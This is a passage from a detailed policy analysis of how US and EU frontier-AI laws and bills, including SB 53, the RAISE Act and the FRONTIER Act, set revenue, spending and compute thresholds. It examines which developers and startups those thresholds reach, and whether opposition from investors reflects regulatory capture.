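Audits were the main complaint in the New York investors' letter of 2025, but Illinois's SB 315 requires only companies above the revenue line to pay for them. The American Innovators Network, which Andreessen Horowitz backs, still opposed the bill. OpenAI, which would have to hire an auditor, endorsed it, as did Build American AI, the nonprofit affiliated with Leading the Future.

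The three state laws now use the same revenue threshold but impose different duties. Large developers have to keep track of the differences, which don't matter to a startup that has never trained a frontier model.

### The Great American AI Act

On 4 June 2026, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page discussion draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. Four other House members, two from each party, joined them, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

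The draft kept the states' revenue line. Its most significant duties fell on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, according to PYMNTS's *Draft AI Legislation Seeks to Plot a Path Around Political Opposition* (2026), which relays an analysis by the law firm Taft. These developers would publish safety frameworks and transparency reports and tell federal authorities about critical incidents. A centre in the Department of Commerce would license private organisations to audit the developers. The audits would happen twice a year, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026).

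In return, states would lose the power to regulate the development of AI models for three years, though they could still regulate how people use them. This preemption would have reached well beyond the frontier laws. Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that Trahan's office named two other California laws the draft would reach. One of them, AB 2013, makes developers publish summaries of their training data and has no exemption for small companies. Preempting it would have given startups direct relief, which they rarely got from changes to the frontier thresholds.

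Taft also expected some costs to reach companies the law does not cover, because large developers would write their new obligations into contracts with suppliers and customers, which no revenue threshold can fully prevent.

House Democrats, labour unions and consumer advocates rejected the draft, and the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* also lists industry groups among its opponents. Public Citizen, a consumer group, said the draft stripped states of the authority to protect consumers, workers and children, according to aicentral's *Free to Build* (2026). On 16 June, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states signed a letter against the three-year freeze, warning that technology companies would use it in court to get state measures struck down.

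The sponsors then split the draft, because a single bill would have gone to as many as eight committees. They introduced the frontier rules as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), on 23 July.

### The three tiers of the FRONTIER Act

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) replaces the $500 million line with a revenue test and a spending test, and a company must meet both. Each test covers the preceding 36 months and includes the company's affiliates.

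| Tier | Test | Main duties added at this tier |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 FLOP, counting later fine-tuning | Publish a report with each new model; report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
| Large frontier developer | Also more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending | Publish and follow a safety framework; hire an outside auditor every year; send regular summaries of risks from internal use; register and pay fees |
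| Very large frontier developer | Also more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending | Retain a licensed verification organisation, which reports at least every six months |

The annual auditor checks whether a company has followed its own framework, while the licensed verifier has to judge whether the framework is good enough, meaning that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. No state frontier law requires an outsider to make that judgment, and only the very largest companies would have to pay for it.

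The bill's spending test resembles the one Ball and Ramakrishnan proposed, but theirs started at $1 billion in a single year. The bill sets the threshold at $1 billion over three years, an average of about $333 million a year, so it would reach smaller laboratories. Unlike their sample clause, the bill also requires revenue, but only $50 million over three years, or less than $17 million a year.

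A laboratory that has trained a frontier model, spent $2 billion in three years and earned $30 million in each of them is a small frontier developer in California but would be a large one under the FRONTIER Act. If it had no sales, it would avoid the higher duties under both measures. A company that earned $600 million last year but spent only $800 million on AI development in three years has the full duties in California but would have only the basic ones under the bill.

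The bill also recalculates each company's position every month, so a developer whose revenue suddenly multiplied would not be treated as below the revenue line until the next calendar year, as it can be in California. The definition of an affiliate probably contains a drafting error. It mentions only control "through an intermediary", so a court reading it literally might not count a parent that owns a laboratory directly.

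### Does the bill spare startups?

Representative Scott Franklin, a Florida Republican and co-sponsor, said the bill covers "only" the handful of companies developing the most powerful models, "not the startups and innovators driving America's AI ecosystem" (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026)). That is true of startups that build on other companies' models but less true of young companies that train frontier models, because the bill's lowest tier, like New York's, has no financial threshold.

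The federal bill would also allow fines of up to $1 million per violation against any frontier developer, including those below the revenue line, with each day counted as a separate violation. California and New York set no fines for frontier developers below that line, so the federal bill is harsher on this small group than the state laws it would replace.

The bill gives startups a protection they had wanted since SB 1047. An official in the Department of Commerce must review the compute, revenue and spending thresholds at least every two years and may raise them but not lower them, so no regulator could extend the law to small firms. The disadvantage is that only Congress could extend the law to a small laboratory that reached frontier abilities with a tenth of the compute.

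The partisan newsletter amuseonx revived the New York investors' argument about auditors. It warned that if only a few organisations qualified as auditors, a company with $5 billion in revenue could tolerate the delays but "a lab of 12 engineers" could not. It acknowledged that only very large developers need a licensed verifier. The ordinary annual audit would not apply to the 12-engineer lab either unless it had spent $1 billion. A shortage of auditors might still delay a laboratory that had just reached the second tier and had 90 days to comply.

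The newsletter makes a better point about emergency powers. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend work on any frontier model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk, whatever the developer's revenue. A provisional order would last up to 45 days, and a renewable final order up to 90. The newsletter argued that a small company's investors might leave and its engineers take other jobs during that time, while Google could wait out the suspension.

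An order would also cover fine-tuned versions of the model unless it excluded them, which matters to startups that adapt open-weight models. It would bind the developer, its affiliates and successors, and anyone who knowingly acted together with them. It would probably not bind a startup whose only connection with the developer was having downloaded the weights. A startup that rented access to the model would lose that access.

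The newsletter also relayed a report that OpenAI's lobbyists were backing provisions of the bill. Trahan's office quoted nine organisations praising the bill in July, and the CCIA was not one of them.

### Whom the preemption clause protects

Section 9 would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas: disclosure about catastrophic risks, outside audits, and incident reporting. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026) names SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as Section 9's targets. States could still pass general laws that do not target AI developers, regulate the use of AI, protect minors, and set rules for their own purchases. The three areas do not include whistleblower protection, so California could probably keep that part of SB 53.

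The clause has no size test. It defines a developer as anyone who builds, trains or owns an AI model, apart from companies that only deploy one. A startup that trains a model with 10^24 FLOP would therefore have no duties under the act, and no state could make it publish a safety plan or report incidents related to catastrophic risk. This would benefit small developers, especially if states would otherwise act on Newsom's 2024 suggestion that small, specialised models deserve attention too.

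The bill would free the largest companies from three state laws in exchange for a federal one with tougher oversight than any of them. At a debate on 1 December, Fiefia complained that "three years is a lifetime in AI" (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). The July text, unlike the June draft, puts no time limit on preemption, so the complaint seems to be about the earlier draft.

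### The dispute over 10^25

On 16 October 2026 Politico reported that Anthropic had been confidentially showing members of Congress its own draft bill. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) summarises the main terms. Independent evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and examine the laboratories, which could pay them. The government could block a model only if it posed an imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's control. Commerce would have to ask a federal judge for an order blocking the model, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*. The draft would also override some state laws on disclosure, outside evaluation and incident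 reporting.

David Sacks, a venture investor and former White House adviser on AI, attacked the draft the next day. A year earlier, he had accused Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026), a partisan account that favours him). In his post on the draft, he asked whether 10^25 FLOP was still the frontier. He wrote that some of the draft's ideas could be reasonable for "true frontier companies" but that the draft as written would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley" (24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026)).

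The 10^25 figure comes from Sacks's account of the draft. If he is right, the threshold is a tenth of the one in California, New York and the FRONTIER Act, and the same as the EU's. His objection to the number is sound, since a training run of that size costs about $14 million at the rough price used earlier, and Mistral very probably passed the threshold in 2024.

Sacks's phrase "most of Silicon Valley" is much harder to defend, since most AI startups train no large models. The price of computing would have to fall to a fourteenth of its present level before a run of 10^25 FLOP cost even $1 million. Sacks did write "eventually", though, and a fixed threshold covers more companies every year. The draft's reach would also depend heavily on whether it combined the compute threshold with a revenue or spending test, as the other American texts do for their main duties. Under tests like those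 in the FRONTIER Act, a startup that spent $14 million would have at most the basic duties.

Safety advocates criticized the same draft for the opposite reason. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz collected their reactions in *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*. He described it as similar to the FRONTIER Act, with stronger transparency rules and preemption but weaker enforcement. Ketan Ramakrishnan, co-author of the proposal for a spending threshold, called it "astonishingly bad". Charlie Bullock, a lawyer who studies AI regulation, thought it "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act on emergency powers and on rulemaking, which he called "almost nonexistent". The weak rulemaking provisions give Sacks some support, because if no agency could write rules, raising a compute threshold that had become too low might take an act of Congress.

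Anthropic confirmed the draft and said it reflected proposals the company had been making to federal and state lawmakers since June. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the company promised a revision after safety advocates criticized the draft. Zvi's *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* quotes the fullest reply, from Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team. He listed four main criticisms, starting with preemption and the power to block models. He said the company would change the preemption wording to make clear that states keep a role in setting standards for evaluators and in regulating a lab's ability to shut down a model. Neither answer addresses Sacks's complaint about startups.

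### The November rewrite

In September, Obernolte still hoped for a committee hearing on the FRONTIER Act in November and a floor vote on a combined package in December. Democrats then won both houses of Congress in the midterm elections. On 19 November, Trahan released a summary of a new version with "floor preemption", under which state laws more protective than the federal one would survive. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that the rewrite would also expand incident reporting and add audits of AI systems that help build new models. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes by 1 December, and Trahan may go ahead without him.

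A federal floor would undo much of what the campaign for one rule was meant to achieve. If the tiers stay as they were in July, the company with $600 million in annual revenue and $800 million in spending over three years would owe no federal audit. Illinois would still require one because its law would be more protective. Companies that train frontier models would have to compare each state duty with the federal one, and Broadband Breakfast asks who would decide which is stricter. Small developers would lose the July text's shield against future state rules on catastrophic risk, because a state law that covered them would nearly always be more protective than a federal law that did not.

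At the debate on 1 December, Matt Schruers, the CCIA's chief executive, argued that inconsistent state requirements cost smaller businesses the most and might lead some services to withdraw from certain states. His example was online age verification, where some laws require companies to check users' ages while restricting the personal data they can use to do it. The FRONTIER Act would not have solved that problem even in its July form, because it left rules protecting minors to the states.

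## Which companies the thresholds reach

Startup groups told lawmakers in Brussels, Sacramento, Albany and Washington that frontier thresholds would catch small companies. The most direct way to check that claim is to count the companies that have trained very large models. Epoch AI lists 33 models, from 12 developers, that it estimates took at least 10^25 FLOP to train, which is the EU's threshold. The list ends in mid-2025.

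Six of the 12 companies are big corporations: Google, Meta, Nvidia, ByteDance, Huawei and the Saudi oil company Aramco. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI are younger, but each has raised billions of dollars. The other three are Mistral, the Chinese developer Zhipu and the American startup Inflection, with two models each. Microsoft hired Inflection's chief executive and most of its staff in March 2024, more than a year before the EU's duties for such models began.

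Only two models on the list, xAI's Grok-3 (4.6 × 10^26) and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 (1.5 × 10^26), have estimates above the American threshold of 10^26. Of the three smaller startups, Zhipu had come closest, with a model at about 36% of the threshold.

These figures are rough because few developers publish their training compute. Epoch AI infers many of them from a model's scores on standard tests, and its estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average when it tested the method on models with known compute. It calls the Claude Opus 4 figure speculative and thinks the true one could be as low as 5 × 10^25. Another 22 models might belong on the list. Outsiders therefore can't be sure which companies a compute threshold covers. This will soon become partly clearer in New York, where a new state office has to publish a list of the large frontier developers that file disclosure statements,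 according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

### Seven developers and five laws

The table applies the tests of five laws and bills to six real developers and a hypothetical one. "All" means the main duties, such as a safety framework. "Basic" means a short report with each new model and reports of serious incidents.

| Developer | Largest training run, estimated (FLOP) | EU systemic-risk tier | SB 1047 (vetoed) | RAISE Act, June 2025 text (replaced) | SB 53 | FRONTIER Act (July 2026 bill) |
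|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 6.4 × 10^25 by mid-2025; later runs assumed above 10^26 | Yes | Yes | Yes | All | Very large tier |
| Anthropic | 1.5 × 10^26 | Yes | Yes | Yes | All | Very large tier |
| xAI | 4.6 × 10^26 | Yes | Yes | Yes | All | Very large tier |
| Mistral | 2.1 × 10^25 | Yes | No | No | None | None |
| Zhipu | 3.6 × 10^25 | Yes, if it offers the model in the EU | No | No | None | None |
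| Safe Superintelligence | Assumed above 10^26 | Only after a release in the EU | Yes | Yes | Basic | Basic |
| Application startup | 1.4 × 10^24, assumed, all of it fine-tuning | No | No | No | None | None |

The compute figures for the first five rows come from Epoch AI's list. The application startup is the company in the earlier example that spends $2 million adapting an open-weight model. Placing the first three companies in the FRONTIER Act's top tier is a judgement based on their size, since none publishes its spending in the form the bill requires.

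xAI's position under SB 53 depends partly on a business that has little to do with frontier models. It merged with the social network X in 2025, and because the law adds up the revenue of affiliates, X's advertising sales count towards the $500 million.

Mistral's revenue does not affect its status in the American columns, because none of its models with a public compute estimate has passed 10^26 operations. The 3,000 chips that trained Mistral Large 3 would need more than two and a half years to perform that many. Mistral is covered in the EU column. However, the Act gives developers until August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into compliance, so Mistral's duties for Mistral Large 2 may not have started.

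The table omits the Chinese developers that most worried American lawmakers because their best-known open-weight models fall below every threshold. Epoch AI puts DeepSeek's V2 at 1.0 × 10^24 FLOP, a tenth of the EU threshold, and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 72B at 7.9 × 10^24. Both companies have since released models that may be larger.

The startup groups were therefore right about a few model developers in Europe and wrong about nearly everyone in the United States. The two American texts that classified developers by compute spending would have put their full duties on one unusual kind of young company, such as Safe Superintelligence. Universities may be an exception to this count. New York exempts accredited colleges engaged in academic research, but Morrison Foerster notes that SB 53 has no such exemption. A Californian university that managed to pay for a run of 10^26 FLOP would therefore have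 the basic duties.

### How many models will pass 10^25 and 10^26

A fixed compute threshold covers more models every year, so a count made in 2025 could mislead legislators writing a law for 2030. GovAI forecast the number of covered models through 2028. The figures are cumulative medians, with 90% ranges in brackets.

| End of year | Models above 10^25 FLOP | Models above 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
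| 2025 | 45 (32–64) | 7 (3–11) |
| 2026 | 77 (51–119) | 24 (12–38) |
| 2027 | 117 (76–201) | 47 (27–81) |
| 2028 | 165 (103–306) | 81 (45–148) |

GovAI's forecast starts from the total computing power used for AI, which GovAI assumes will grow by a factor of about 4.1 each year. That rate is a weighted average of two estimates, 3.4 and 6.3, with the lower one given three times the weight. GovAI then assumes that 40% of the compute goes into training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in 2027 and 2028. It divides this compute among models of different sizes in the proportions seen from 2017 to 2023, when each tenfold step up in model size received roughly ten times as much compute in total. To get the ranges, GovAI ran the calculation 1,000 times with varying assumptions. When it applied the same method to 2020 through 2023, every actual count fell inside the predicted range.

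Epoch AI started instead from the largest single training run, projecting spending on it and then how many other models would come close to it. Its median of about 30 models above 10^26 by the start of 2027 is close to GovAI's 24, though its scenarios range from about 10 to 80. The agreement is weaker evidence than it seems because both forecasts use Epoch AI's database of notable models, which leaves out many smaller ones. GovAI says its medians are therefore more likely to be too low than too high.

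Startups care about the number of companies a threshold reaches, which is much smaller than the number of models. Epoch AI's list has 33 models from 12 developers, an average of 2.75 each, and OpenAI made eight of them. At the same ratio, 81 models above 10^26 at the end of 2028 would come from about 30 developers, and 165 models above 10^25 from about 60. The true numbers are probably lower, because the leading companies keep adding models, which raises the average per company.

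Falling compute prices are a bigger long-term problem for small companies. GovAI cites an estimate that AI chips become about 1.65 times more efficient each year. If the price of compute falls at the same rate, a run of 10^26 FLOP, which costs roughly $140 million today, would cost $14 million in about four and a half years. A startup that raised $20 million could then come under SB 53's basic duties, as it already could under the EU's systemic-risk tier. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, observed in an analysis of how to regulate frontier models that a compute threshold set among the most expensive models would "automatically exempt smaller developers", but this holds only if the threshold keeps rising.

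A regulator can raise a compute threshold from time to time, as the FRONTIER Act would allow, or define it relative to the largest training run so far. On GovAI's forecast, raising the bill's threshold to 10^27 operations would cut the number of models covered by the end of 2028 from 81 to 27. GovAI also expects about 14 to 16 new models each year from 2025 to 2028 to be within a factor of ten of the largest run, with a range of 6 to 35. A relative threshold would spare startups far behind the frontier without any new decision by officials. It would also release a developer from its duties merely because a competitor had trained a larger model, which makes sense only if a model's danger depends on how far ahead of the others it is.

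The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, points out that the EU's AI Act already contains a version of this idea, because it defines "high-impact capabilities" by comparison with the most advanced models. The think tank wants Congress to have a federal AI centre write a changing definition based on dangerous capabilities. That would bring back the problem that a developer may not know until after training whether a law covers it.

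A revenue threshold avoids most of this drift because cheaper training doesn't raise a startup's revenue. Under SB 53, a company that passes 10^26 FLOP in 2031 for $14 million would have only the basic duties unless its annual revenue also exceeded $500 million. This protects ordinary startups better than any compute threshold, but it also exempts a few companies with enormous resources.

### A laboratory with $7 billion and no product

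Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, founded Safe Superintelligence (SSI) in June 2024. The company has raised $7 billion, according to Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026). Exame's *Nvidia investe na startup mais secreta da IA* (2026) put its value at about $32 billion, even though it had given no public demonstration in two years. In July 2026 Nvidia took a substantial stake in SSI, which said the deal would let it increase its computing power tenfold within 12 months, according to Dina's *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute* (2026).

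Safe Superintelligence keeps its research secret, so outsiders can only guess whether it has already trained a model above 10^26 FLOP. It can afford to, since one such run would cost $140 million, or 2% of the money it has raised. With ten times its present compute, it will probably pass the threshold in 2027 if it hasn't already.

A head-count test would also miss Safe Superintelligence. It had about 20 employees when investors valued it at $30 billion in 2025, according to JNS's *Israel-raised pioneer’s Safe Superintelligence startup raises $2b*, which relays a *Wall Street Journal* report. The company resembles other small startups in revenue and staff, and only its spending sets it apart.

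The same report says the company planned to release no products until it had built superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms experts in nearly every field. A laboratory that releases nothing has no transparency report to publish under SB 53. It also doesn't have to send the state the regular summaries of risks from internal use that large developers send, which would be the most useful information a regulator could get about a secretive laboratory. California would therefore learn nothing about the company's research unless something went wrong. Exame reports that Nvidia agreed to invest only after getting "rare access" to that research.

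The exemption has a reasonable defence. Nobody outside the company can misuse a model that it hasn't released, which removes one large class of risks. Once the company sells a successful product, its revenue will bring it under the full duties. That may happen soon, since Globes reported in August 2026 that the company could be about to unveil its first product.

But thieves can steal the weights of an unreleased model, and a model can escape its developer's control before anyone buys access to it. The full duties may also take effect late. Suppose Safe Superintelligence launched a product in January 2027 and earned $2 billion that year in equal monthly amounts. Under SB 53's previous-year test, it would become a large frontier developer only in January 2028. If the FRONTIER Act were law, the company would count as large under its monthly test on 1 February 2027, once January's sales had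 passed $50 million, provided it had also spent $1 billion. The company's safety framework would be due 90 days after that date or a year after the law's enactment, whichever came later.

But the federal bill would also exempt it until it had those sales. Representative Scott Franklin, in the sponsors' announcement from the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, said the bill spared smaller innovators by "tying coverage to substantial AI research and development investments". The spending condition does spare them. But a company must meet both the spending and revenue conditions to enter the second tier, so the revenue condition can exempt only companies that have already spent at least $1 billion on AI development in three years, which no ordinary startup has done. A laboratory that already has customers, such as Thinking Machines Lab with its service for fine-tuning open-weight models, would lose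 the exemption after $50 million in sales, a low figure for a company that spends a billion.

The U.S. House text requires the responsible official to set each threshold so that it covers the developers whose activities present catastrophic risk. But the official could not extend coverage to a company with no sales, because that would mean lowering a threshold, which the bill doesn't allow.

Probably few companies have trained models above 10^26 FLOP without also having large revenue. Every developer above that level on Epoch AI's list has large revenue, and Safe Superintelligence is the clearest known case of a company that may have the compute but not the revenue. Still, a law about catastrophic risk can fail because of a single company it doesn't cover.

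### Using research spending instead

Ball and Ramakrishnan proposed a test that would cover companies spending $1 billion a year on advanced AI research. Safe Superintelligence would meet it, even without selling anything, if it spent its $7 billion evenly over three years, an average of $2.3 billion a year. Because the test also counts spending planned for the current year, the company's duties could begin before its largest training run.

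Ball and Ramakrishnan count five to ten American firms at the frontier, and they would regulate a company's conduct as well as its models. A company might fail to guard a valuable training method that a foreign government then steals, or quietly abolish the internal committee meant to check its decisions. Neither failure could be detected by examining the company's models. They also suggest that companies report new dangerous abilities at regular intervals, not only when they release something. This change would matter more than the choice of threshold for a laboratory that releases nothing.

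A spending test would also help companies that operate in several states. Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that two states with the same compute threshold could disagree on whether to count the compute used for failed runs or synthetic data, so one state's law could cover a model that the other's exempts. Accountants already have rules for measuring what a company spends, though they would still have to decide which spending was for advanced AI.

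The FRONTIER Act counts spending on AI development, training, fine-tuning, modification, security and evaluation. Ball and Ramakrishnan's clause is narrower, covering only work on general-purpose models trained on large and varied data. A bank's spending on fraud-detection software would count under the bill, but the bank would have no duties because it hadn't trained a model above 10^26 FLOP. Because security and evaluation count, a laboratory just below the spending threshold could bring itself under heavier duties by spending more on safety.

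One objection Ball and Ramakrishnan discuss is that companies might split their research among several legal entities to keep each one under the threshold. They answer that courts and regulators already deal with this trick in banking and labour law, and that it would be especially obvious among so few companies. Their answer seems right, particularly if the law adds up the spending of affiliates, as the FRONTIER Act does.

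The other objection is that dangerous abilities could become cheap to develop, so that companies far behind the frontier could build models that help someone make a biological weapon. They concede that they have no "very good answer" to this. Spending and revenue tests would miss those companies, and eventually fixed compute tests would too. Newsom raised this objection to SB 1047, and no threshold that protects small developers can fully resolve it.

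### What the duties cost

Startup advocates based much of their case on compliance costs, but the figures they offered were rarely about frontier duties. The $600 billion estimate from the trade group CCIA was about the federal budget, and New York's $10.4 million figure is the state's own cost of carrying out the RAISE Act.

The best figure from a company comes from Mistral's chief executive, who described a compliance team of five to French legislators. If each person costs $300,000 a year, including overheads, the team costs $1.5 million a year, and only part of that is for the AI Act.

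The share of the training budget that this takes up depends on the threshold:

- At the EU's threshold, a run costs about $14 million, and the team adds about 11%.
- At the American threshold, a run costs about $140 million, and the team adds about 1%.

An 11% surcharge could affect whether a young company trains a model at all, while a 1% surcharge is smaller than the uncertainty in chip rental prices. The startup groups' argument about costs is therefore strongest at the EU threshold, at least for a company that trains one model a year just above it.

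The basic duties in California and New York are cheaper still. A published model card can serve as the report on a new model, so one full-time employee could probably handle the work. At the same assumed salary, that employee would cost about 0.2% as much as a single threshold-size run. The federal bill requires a little more. According to the summary from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, every frontier developer must include risk assessments in its published report, while SB 53 requires summaries of them only from large developers. The June draft set a revenue threshold even for ordinary frontier developers, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, but the July bill has none at that level. For such a company, the fines would be a greater worry than the paperwork, since the maximum for one day, $1 million, is more than three years of that employee's pay.

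Audits are harder to price because hardly any companies have yet hired an auditor to check a frontier safety framework. A company that only just meets the FRONTIER Act's $1 billion condition spends about $333 million a year on AI development, so an annual audit would have to cost $3.3 million to take up even 1% of that. In Illinois, where the audit requirement starts at $500 million in revenue, 1% of revenue at the threshold would be $5 million. Delay would probably cost more. If a shortage of auditors held up a release by a month, a company with $500 million in annual revenue that depended on the new model could lose many times the auditor's fee.

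## Challengers or cover for large firms: the evidence tested

Frontier AI laws put few or no duties on nearly all startups, but investors and startup groups fought most of these laws. Whether they did so on behalf of real challengers or as cover for large firms depends partly on why companies seek or resist regulation, which economists studied long before AI policy existed.

### Who wants regulation, according to economists

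The economist George Stigler argued in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971) that industries usually obtain the regulation they live under and shape it for their own benefit. American oil refiners, for example, had won limits on imports that cost the public at least $5 billion a year. Stigler argued that they sought these limits instead of a cash subsidy because they would have had to share the cash with every new company that started refining. He concluded that any industry with enough political power will try to control who can enter it.

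People now call this regulatory capture, although Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"* that Stigler never used the phrase in his article. A retrospective in ProMarket lists five weaknesses in the article, starting with its claim that industry acquires regulation "as a rule". Stigler did allow for exceptions, such as heavy taxes on whiskey.

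Stigler also noticed that small firms often benefit from regulation. When the government allocated oil import quotas, the smallest refineries received quotas equal to 11.4% of the oil they processed, and the largest received 3.8%. He explained that a firm's political strength does not depend only on how much it produces. Exempting small AI developers from a law follows the same pattern, but this can happen without investors campaigning for it. For example, the first revenue threshold in SB 53 came from a figure Anthropic had proposed.

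Bruce Yandle explained in *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983) how two different groups can support the same rule. Bootleggers, who sell alcohol illegally, and Baptists, who object to drinking, both favour laws that close bars on Sundays. The Baptists make the moral argument for these laws, which send customers to the bootleggers. Yandle had reviewed proposed regulations for the US government in the 1970s, and was surprised that some companies feared he would get rid of costly rules.

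Yandle wrote about groups that want a rule, but the same pattern can occur among groups that want to stop one. *Bootleggers & Baptists* (2018), a working paper, applies his theory to a period of deregulation.

Each side of the AI debate can use Yandle's theory of bootleggers and Baptists against the other. In a 2023 essay, Marc Andreessen cast safety campaigners as the Baptists and the heads of AI companies as the bootleggers. His critics reverse the roles, saying that startup founders and open-source developers make the sympathetic argument while the largest companies benefit when a bill fails. Proving the founders sincere would therefore not settle the dispute, because the Baptists in Yandle's theory are sincere too.

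### The critics' case

The critics' best argument is that if a bill's text puts its duties on a handful of very large developers, defeating it mainly helps those developers, whatever the campaigners say about startups.

Corporate Europe Observatory claims that in Brussels, Mistral and Aleph Alpha, "together with Big Tech, successfully captured the policy-making process". It reports that 78% of senior Commission officials' meetings on AI in 2023 were with corporate interests, and that Cédric O and Arthur Mensch sat on a French government committee on generative AI alongside Meta and Google. After Microsoft invested in Mistral, Green members of the European Parliament asked two commissioners to examine whether Mistral had been a front for Microsoft's lobbying.

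These facts show that companies had much better access than their critics did, but not that the startups were working for the large firms. The 78% figure covers companies of all sizes, and sitting on a committee with Google is weak evidence of an alliance with it.

Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator presented SB 1047 as a way for market leaders to keep out rivals. Transformer argued against this view, noting that no large technology company had publicly supported the bill. Under Stigler's theory, incumbents should welcome a barrier to entry, so their opposition suggests that they did not see the bill as one.

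In Techdirt's *VC Bros Claimed They Backed Trump To Protect AI* (2026), Mike Masnick argues instead that Andreessen and Horowitz wanted access to power for themselves and never had much interest in policy for small firms. Much of his evidence for this motive consists of other people's remarks, including an interview with the investor Jason Calacanis. But he also points to an event in 2026 that tests all three explanations.

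### The advocates' case

Andreessen and Horowitz argue, much as Stigler did, that successful companies "pull the rope ladder up behind them" by obtaining rules that new firms cannot afford to follow. A startup that is exempt today may still have reason to worry, because training gets cheaper, officials may be able to move a threshold, and a rule for large developers may reduce the supply of open models. Some of these worries were justified. SB 1047, for example, would at first have let a California agency lower the fine-tuning threshold.

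Critics of safety rules often draw a historical parallel. An opinion piece by Malone News (2026) notes that the large Chicago meatpackers supported federal inspection from 1891 because it reopened European markets to their products. The dispute in 1906 was largely over who would pay for inspection. Senator Albert Beveridge wanted the packers to pay, but they persuaded Congress to leave the cost with the Treasury. The law also extended compliance costs to their smaller competitors.

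The parallel is a fair warning, but the frontier laws put the costs on larger developers instead. New York charges only large frontier developers for the office that supervises them. The FRONTIER Act would also collect fees only from developers above its second threshold. Such rules give the largest companies little protection from new rivals and may even help rivals still below the threshold.

Malone News also argues that the industry pays for the campaign to regulate it. It says Anthropic's employees gave about $12 million to federal campaigns in the 2026 cycle, compared with $220,000 in 2023 and 2024. These figures need some caution because they come from a hostile writer relaying another writer's research. But Anthropic's own donations to Public First Action leave little doubt that a leading incumbent spent heavily to promote safety rules.

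### What Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator own

Both firms own shares in OpenAI. OpenAI (2026) announced on 31 March that Andreessen Horowitz had co-led part of a $122 billion funding round that valued OpenAI at $852 billion. OpenAI was then earning $2 billion a month, an annual rate 48 times the revenue threshold in California and New York.

The size of Y Combinator's stake is less certain. John Gruber (2026), a technology writer, puts it at about 0.6%, which would be worth just over $5 billion at that valuation, but his only source is an unnamed person who knows several OpenAI investors. The connection itself is not in doubt, since an offshoot called YC Research provided OpenAI's early funding in 2016, when Sam Altman was Y Combinator's president. The stake was worth much less in 2024, when Y Combinator organised the founders' letter.

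A stake of this size gives Y Combinator a reason to care about rules for OpenAI, but some rules matter much more than others:

- The maximum penalty under SB 53 is $1 million, and a 0.6% shareholder's part of it would be $6,000.
- SB 1047 allowed a first fine of up to 10% of a model's compute cost. On a $140 million model, the shareholder's part would be $84,000.
- If a ban on releasing a model reduced OpenAI's value by 1%, the shareholder would lose about $51 million.

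An investor that cared only about its OpenAI shares would therefore fight a release ban and largely ignore a transparency law. Y Combinator's record fits this well. It campaigned against SB 1047 and the RAISE Act, both of which could stop a release, and did not register opposition to SB 53. But an accelerator that cared only about its startups might have acted the same way, because a release ban also threatens the supply of open models.

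Andreessen has a separate interest in Meta. Meta's *Leadership and governance* lists him as a director since June 2008 and a member of the board's Risk & Strategy Committee. Meta is an incumbent, and Techdirt calls it "the most anti-little tech company around". It was also the main American supplier of open-weight models during the fight over SB 1047, so Andreessen's interests as a Meta director and as a startup investor could have aligned on that bill.

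Andreessen Horowitz also has stakes in young laboratories. It joined Safe Superintelligence's first funding round in 2024 and led Thinking Machines Lab's seed round in 2025. Hochul helped Safe Superintelligence when she replaced New York's spending test with a revenue test, which the company can avoid while it has no sales. There is no evidence that Andreessen Horowitz proposed the change.

A venture firm earns most of its profit from the few investments that grow very large. A $500 million revenue threshold exempts those companies only until they outgrow it, so it is worth less to their investors than to the startups that will never reach it. This may be the simplest explanation of why an exemption did not satisfy Andreessen Horowitz. If so, the firm's interests differ from those of most of the startups it speaks for, even if it isn't protecting today's incumbents.

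### The joint statement with Microsoft

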